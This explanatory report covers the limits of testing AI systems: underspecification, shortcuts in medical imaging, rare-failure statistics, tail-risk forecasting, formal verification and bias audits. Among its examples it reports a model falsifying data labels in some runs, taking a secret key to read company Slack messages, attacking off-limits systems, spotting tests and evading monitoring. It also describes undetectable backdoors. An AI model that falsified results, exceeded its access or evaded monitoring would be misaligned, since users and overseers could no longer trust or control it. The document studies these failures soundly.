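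Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. The average fell because pixelation makes the task harder for every copy. The wider spread is the sign of underspecification. It arose because the copies had learned to depend on different things. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread was much smaller for some other alterations, such as extra brightness (0.3 points).

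In a second experiment, on gender stereotypes, the researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how much a pronoun's gender affected the models' answers in sentences where "he" or "she" might refer to someone with a particular occupation. The correlation between this effect and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Developers could therefore choose a model that relies less on stereotypes without giving up accuracy, but they could not identify it from the ordinary test.

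The researchers also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant. Two models that differed only in their random seed both changed many of their predictions, but mostly at different points in patients' records. A doctor using one model would have received different warnings from a doctor using the other.

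The evidence was less clear for ten models that diagnose skin conditions. Their accuracy seemed to vary on some skin types, but for most skin types the variation was no larger than chance would produce. However, the researchers changed little besides the random seed. Developers also make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size, so models probably vary more than these experiments found.

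### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the model is supposed to learn. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink. Doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer well in the training images. It would be useless in a clinic where the model is supposed to help the doctor make that judgment.

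Shortcuts can arise with or without underspecification. If the ink contains information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image does not, the model with the best score has to use the ink, and retraining with another seed will not change that. If the lesion itself contains enough information, some models with top scores may use the ink and others may not. Training several copies can help distinguish the two cases. A defect that appears in every copy probably comes from the data, whereas one that varies widely between copies reflects underspecification.

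Researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would examine. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained models to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

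The models trained and tested on images in which a black rectangle covered the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions. By comparison, a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and position during the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia. Models trained on full images did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything except the lungs.

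The heart remains visible in some of these images, and fluid can show just outside the lungs, so success without the lungs does not always prove that a model used a shortcut. The researchers asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to make diagnoses from such images. The images with the lungs hidden included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The models must have been using something that the resident did not recognise as a sign of disease. In some full images, they used a pacemaker, which is common in patients with an enlarged heart but does not cause one. In images with the lungs hidden, they also used regions at the edge of the image, and the researchers could not say why.

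When the researchers tested the models on X-rays from a different collection, the AUC of the models trained on images without lungs fell to between 0.52 and 0.58. The models trained on full images did better, but reached only 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the condition. Tests on held-out PadChest images had not revealed this weakness, because the same shortcuts work on those images.

The same researchers also tested models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Hiding the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of glaucoma, reduced the models' performance almost to chance, so they were relying on the right part of the image. But further tests showed that the apparent size of the disc strongly affected their answers, although size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The models may therefore have been using the disc for the wrong reason, which hiding it could not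 reveal.

### Whether large models still have these problems

Current language models are far larger than the networks in these experiments and learn from much more varied data, which might make them rely less on shortcuts. Several groups have tested this with medical questions that come with an image and a choice of answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on questions based on two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, first with the images and then without them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

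| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without image | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

On the JAMA questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same with the images, but without them Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 10 points and o3 only about 2. Someone who saw only the scores with the images would have had no reason to expect this difference.

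A high score without images could mean that the written description of the patient is enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians said require the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. The images add almost 29 points, so the model does use them. But it also gets many answers right for some other reason, such as clues in the list of options or memory of questions available online.

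In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it still chose the new correct answer about half the time. Part of the fall may have occurred because the new images were harder to interpret.

A model can score well on a test of image interpretation without processing any images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test of chest X-ray interpretation. On the held-out questions, it did better than all the leading models they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The model had come out a year before the test, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The held-out questions had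 the same hidden patterns as the training questions, and the model could use these patterns to answer correctly without the X-rays. A hospital that chose its software by this score would choose a model that cannot process X-rays.

Even if a test can be passed through shortcuts, a particular model may not take them when the image is available. Removing a single clue and leaving everything else in place gives better evidence of whether it does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found 306 medical questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they edited the options to remove this difference without changing the medical content, the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, even though the models still had the images. The errors moved mainly towards the edited options, as one would expect if length had been a clue. The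 effect is modest but large enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

It is harder to establish whether large models are underspecified in the strict sense, because researchers would have to pretrain the same model many times, which is expensive. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used small models instead. They pretrained 278 models, varying only the random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The final losses were all within 5% of each other.

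They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On held-out questions of the same kind, the typical model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, the models' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%. Neither the loss nor the held-out score helped much in identifying the models that did well on mixed questions. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on those questions, and a random selection of 27 would be expected to include one or two.

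Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of a good one. The outputs became more similar, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed at about 7%. Training the poor models to match the good one's activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) instead raised accuracy to about 28%. So two models can give similar outputs on most ordinary text and still differ in what they can learn next. Matching activations also helped in two ordinary language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, though both are tiny by current standards.

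Other evidence suggests that training is more stable than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found that, apart from a few outliers, the models developed very consistently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds first become more alike during training, then diverge sharply. They later slowly converge again, except in smaller models. This happens faster in larger models, so if the trend continues, random seeds may matter less in the largest ones. But agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, and underspecification would be expected to show up mainly on unusual inputs.

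### How far harder tests and more varied data help

In the worked example, the lender can make the two models agree by adding to the training data one past borrower who had a steady income but no savings account and who repaid. Both models must then have w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. The lender can instead leave the training unchanged, use the input (1, 0) as a stress test, and discard any model that gives the wrong answer. In general, each new kind of example or test rules out some of the models that fitted the old data.

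This does not have to make a model less accurate, because underspecification means that good models are already among the candidates. D'Amour and colleagues trained a model to predict kidney injury without time-of-day data, and it did just as well on the ordinary test as the models that had used that data.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. When the researchers added one disease, existing models often raised their estimates for unrelated diseases as well. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's scores for every other condition tested. The models had apparently learned that a patient with one disease is likely to have others.

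The researchers then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays, which largely removed the shortcut. The new model outperformed a comparable one trained only on the real images, including on five of six conditions in X-rays from elsewhere. But each edited image had only one added disease, so the model learned a smaller shortcut in the opposite direction. It tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease when one was already present.

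A model can learn the wrong rule even when its training data strongly favour the right one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would move "can" instead. The two rules give the same result on simple sentences, so training on these alone does not determine which rule a model learns. When 90% of the training data favoured the correct rule, most of the six-layer models learned it and scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different results. But some, which differed from the others only in their random seed, learned the crude rule and scored 0%. A developer who trained one model would therefore still have to test it on such sentences to find out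 which rule it had learned.

Test designers also have difficulty removing shortcuts from their questions. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test about brain scans, balances the answers and removes wording that gives them away. Guessing would score 39.5%, and the best method without images scores 49.4%. That advantage over guessing is smaller than on any other medical test in the comparison, but the score is about the same as that of clinicians, who averaged 48.9% on a sample of the questions while looking at the scans. Wang and colleagues went further and assembled 1,000 questions that models without images answered correctly only 5.2% of the time. They call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free because they could remove only the kinds of clue they had looked for.

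Researchers commonly recommend testing on data from another hospital, and such a test exposed the weakness of the PadChest models. But it cannot reveal a shortcut that works at both hospitals. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that detected COVID-19 in X-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts, some of which also worked on outside data. Removing a known shortcut is not always possible either. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drinks beer, which a knee cannot show. The models relied on clues such as differences between X-ray machines. When the researchers tried to remove these, the models used other patterns, and their predictions got only slightly worse.

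Stress tests and varied data work best when people know in advance which features to separate. When Yang and Park supplied their models with the true positions of the cities, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. For most tasks, nobody has comparable information to supply. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, those that handled spelling mistakes best were hardly more likely than the rest to handle misleading word overlap.

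The way tests are run also limits what their results show. A rare failure may not appear unless the sample is very large, some models can detect that they are being tested, and a result may no longer hold once the model or its users change. A developer can still learn a lot by training several copies, comparing them on inputs that matter for the intended use, and examining the cases where they disagree. Disagreement reveals that the training data did not determine the model's answer, even in cases nobody had thought to check, but this method cannot reveal a shortcut that all the copies share.

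## How rare errors escape both testing and proof

If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a test with 500 cases will probably miss it, even if the tester recognises every wrong output. The number of cases mainly determines how much a clean result rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 1% of inputs therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 tests in a row.

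The tester can then find the failure rate p at which all n tests would pass only 1 time in 20, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% (the exact solution is 2.95%).

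Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has never seen a certain complication in 50 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6%. This means that if the true rate were at or above that bound, at least 95% of such series would include the complication at least once. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

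The rule also implies that a developer needs about three million tests without a failure to support a claimed failure rate below one in a million.

A small test can easily miss a failure that a larger one finds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research gave the company's new model a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of missing the falsification entirely.

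### A simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI also estimated how often Astra would misbehave as a coding assistant inside the company. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to coding models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new last turn. Another language model simulated the computer, returning plausible results for Astra's commands. A monitor, also a language model, then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, relying on Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

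Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or about 1 per 1,600 tasks (0.063%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. Over 100 million similar tasks, Astra's rate would mean about 63,000 serious flags. Because that estimate is based on 34 flags, chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 43,000 to 88,000.

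Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the most serious level, in the simulation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, there would be about 5,500 such actions over 100 million tasks.

The figure of 5,500 is an upper 95% bound rather than a forecast, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can mislead when people use them to make further predictions. It recommends starting from an explicit prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updating it with the results. But when nothing has failed, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior, and the simulation can't show which prior is right. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected number of severity-4 actions in 100 million tasks is about 1,800.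 Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, halves that to about 900.

Even the upper bound holds only if the monitor catches every severity-4 action. If it catches half of them, the bound doubles to about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, which makes a monitor that depends on it less reliable. The monitor also raises false alarms. In OpenAI's experience, the severity-4 flag has only ever gone off by mistake or in tests staged to check the monitor.

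The tasks must also resemble real use. OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record out of pairs of real and simulated ones, and the model chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The tasks came from OpenAI staff, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. Since Astra produced only the last turn, the simulation is also weak evidence about misbehaviour that builds up over a long session.

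Results from other settings may be a poor guide too. In a test modelled on an earlier security incident, Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. On the coding tasks, serious flags fell by only about half. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's claims partly because the improvement was much smaller in the more realistic settings.

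### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers did the same arithmetic for aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

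Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before.

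Butler and Finelli allowed for one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But as they also pointed out, somebody has to judge the answers, and for a chatbot, judging three million answers is usually a bigger obstacle than generating them.

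Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If deaths occurred at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

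Driverless cars have since covered a distance that seemed remote in 2016. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% |
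| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |

The last row implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human figures. For example, it raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for those not reported to the police. But outside researchers reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

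At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would only just count as evidence of an improvement. That rate is only a rough guide for Waymo, because the company's comparison leaves out motorways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), a report by a French technology site, notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the three months to June. At that pace it would take 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, though a growing fleet would take less time.

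Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths, and right that a few million miles could be enough to assess injuries. Driving injuries are frequent enough to count, and people largely agree on what a crash is. Most uses of language models lack these two advantages.

One objection to their calculation is that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without many precautions, and that the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The post still finds that strong claims are hard to prove, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it. For a large neural network, that earlier confidence is hard to justify, since nobody can inspect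 the design the way an engineer inspects a braking system.

### Estimating failures that have not happened yet

A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Developers can learn more from each test question by estimating the probability of a harmful answer than by recording whether a single answer was harmful. That probability may be above zero even for a question the model nearly always handles well.

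*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how five small models trained to refuse harmful requests responded to 313 of them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

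An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its rare errors could inflate these figures. Suppose a model gave only harmless answers, 10,000 per request, and the judge wrongly labeled one in 10,000 of them harmful. About 63% of requests would then appear to have at least one harmful answer. Measuring rarer failures therefore requires a more accurate judge.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced it with importance sampling, which draws samples from a different model that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the difference in probability. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version. Out of 500 answers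 from the unsafe version, about 50 will be that answer. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total is about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, so an outsider who sees only the answers can't use it. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the original can give a harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

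These estimates concern one question at a time, and users will ask millions of questions that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst of those questions will be. It draws on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Such estimates are possible because the largest values in a sample often grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger.

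Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The tenth most dangerous (the top 1% cutoff) has a 10^−6 probability of producing harmful instructions, and the most dangerous (the top 0.1% cutoff) has a 10^−4 probability. Jones and colleagues used a pattern in which every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is 4/6 here.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Probability of harm from the worst question | Basis |
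|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The real method fits a line through the ten most dangerous questions in the test rather than two. In this example, the developer would learn that a model that seemed to pose negligible risk will probably be asked a question to which it gives harmful instructions once in every 60 attempts.

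To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. But the better method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

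In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly, but real users could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled repeated answers and checked whether each contained a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst question would produce the keyword more than half the time.

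All such forecasts assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. Attackers break this assumption by learning from failed attempts, and ordinary users break it by finding new uses for a model. Small changes in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The UK's AI Security Institute found the same sensitivity when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra went beyond the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

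The forecasts also rest on the assumption that the ten most dangerous test questions already show how the extremes behave. A model might fail only when a message contains an unusual date format. If no test question contains one, the ten highest scores will follow a smooth line with no sign of the failure. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, but a popular chatbot receives billions. The forecasts cover only behaviour that someone chose in advance to measure, so a forecast of chemical-weapons instructions would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

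### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, so it doesn't depend on which ones a tester tries. For example, the lender's second model outputs 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 and approves a loan when the output is at least 0.6. Suppose both inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1. If x1 is at least 0.9, the output is at least 0.63 whatever x2 is, so the model approves every such applicant.

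A neural-network verifier is a program that attempts such proofs for larger models. A user supplies the network, a region of inputs, and a condition the outputs should meet. The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before it does either.

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear parts. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a network might take one input x between 0 and 2 and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and the user might want to prove that the output is never negative. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the condition, because the method ignores that both terms depend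 on the same x.

The verifier can then split the problem at the point where the second ReLU switches on. If x is at most 1, the second part is zero and the output is x, which is not negative. If x is more than 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1. Both cases meet the condition, so the proof is complete.

One uncertain ReLU gives two cases, two give up to four, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers can use bounds to eliminate most of these cases, but not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a counterexample exists in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it only requires running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or prove that none exists, would also lead to fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and computer scientists believe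 those problems have no fast general solution. The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. For example, they checked whether a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks are close to ideal for verification because they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers can state in advance what must not happen.

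Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the international competition for these tools, teams have a limited time to check each network for a given property. Many of the networks in recent rounds had between some thousands and a few million parameters. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has about 138 million, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 11,000 times as many. A verifier that can handle a network for a small region of inputs may also fail on a larger region.

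Proof is limited by missing specifications as well as by the size of models. Nobody can prove that an image classifier recognises cats, because that property has no specification. The property usually proved is robustness, meaning that no change smaller than a set amount to the pixels of a given photograph alters the label. Such a proof covers every slight variation of that photograph, but it does not establish that the label was correct, and it does not apply to a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

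Ordinary software is easier to verify when it has clear parts and limited interactions. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical systems, such as aircraft computers, is practical only if engineers design the systems to suit it. Small parameter updates produce a network that has not been designed for verification.

Proving properties of suitable software has recently become much less laborious. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs. Such work used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs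 shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Claude is far too large for anyone to verify, but that did not matter here because people could state exactly what a memory error is, the code consisted of instructions with defined meanings, and a separate program checked every step of the proof. The proofs still cover only the properties that somebody stated, so a library that never crashes with a memory error can still calculate the wrong answer.

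More testing of a trained network cannot always make up for the lack of a proof that it behaves correctly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a fault in it that no efficient test of its outputs will detect. Their proof covers only faults planted deliberately, so it does not show that faults from ordinary training are equally hard to detect.

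## How biased decisions are measured when no rule can be read

A bias can go unnoticed even when it affects decisions every day. A trained network may treat applicants with certain surnames differently even though it contains no written rule to do so, so testers have to infer the bias from many decisions.

### Why deleting an attribute does not remove the bias

The simplest precaution is to delete protected attributes, such as race, sex and religion, from the data. This often fails because other inputs, called proxies, contain much of the same information.

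Suppose a lender's staff approved 60% of applicants from group A but only 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B. A developer deletes group membership from the records, keeps each applicant's district, and trains a model to imitate the staff's decisions. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group A live in the north, compared with 20% of group B. The staff therefore approved 56% of northern applicants (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 44% of southern ones. A model that reproduces these two rates, without access to group membership, still approves 53.6% of group A and 46.4% of group B, a gap of 7.2 points.

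More inputs make the problem worse. If together they identify an applicant's group 95% of the time, the same calculation gives a gap of 16.2 points, most of the original 20. The preference for the north is easy to see in a model with one input but hard to see in a large network, where it is spread over many weights.

Anonymised résumés have the same weakness. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The researchers made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the candidate's languages alone, but not gender. Its score for identifying gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with languages alone. It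 rose to 0.77 when the résumé also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Deleting the languages too may not hide a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 résumés the same language, English, and varied only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. Language models still identified the candidate's background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model.

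A model that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it, so whether it does has to be measured from its decisions. When Chen and Xiao had models score the résumés for suitability, any consistent difference between the scores of minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, a tester runs a model on two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Models are easier to test than employers because a tester can run a model on both versions of a résumé separately, thousands of times, while an employer might notice the same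 résumé arriving under two names.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of loan applications through a model, and the applications in each pair are identical except that one applicant is a woman and the other is a man. In 940 pairs, the model makes the same decision for both applicants. In 40 pairs it approves only the woman, and in 20 it approves only the man. The approval rate is therefore 2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

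Some decisions flip by chance, because many models choose their words partly at random and a trivial edit can tip a borderline case. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would be if the attribute made no difference. In that case, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. If b and c are the numbers of flips in the two directions, the test statistic is:

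(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 20²/60, or 6.67. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.01. The formula does not use the 940 pairs without a flip. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a correction for small samples that raises the p-value here to 0.014.

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. But a tester who does not know which attributes matter may try 50 of them. If none has an effect, this threshold still produces 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.05/50 = 0.001. The 2-point shift then no longer counts as significant and goes unreported, but if it is real, it would mean 20,000 extra approvals for women per million applications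 from each sex.

A larger test can solve the problem. The table shows what happens if the tester runs four times as many pairs and the proportions stay the same.

| Pairs | Only the woman approved | Only the man approved | Shift | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2 points | 6.67 | About 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 80 | 2 points | 26.67 | About 0.0000002 |

The bias is the same size in both rows, but only the larger test detects it under the corrected threshold. An audit that finds no bias may therefore have been too small to detect it.

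*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a tool for testing résumé software that uses a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. With 50 attributes, the 2-point shift would count as significant if at least nine others had smaller p-values. The tester finds more real biases this way, but some of the reported ones are probably false.

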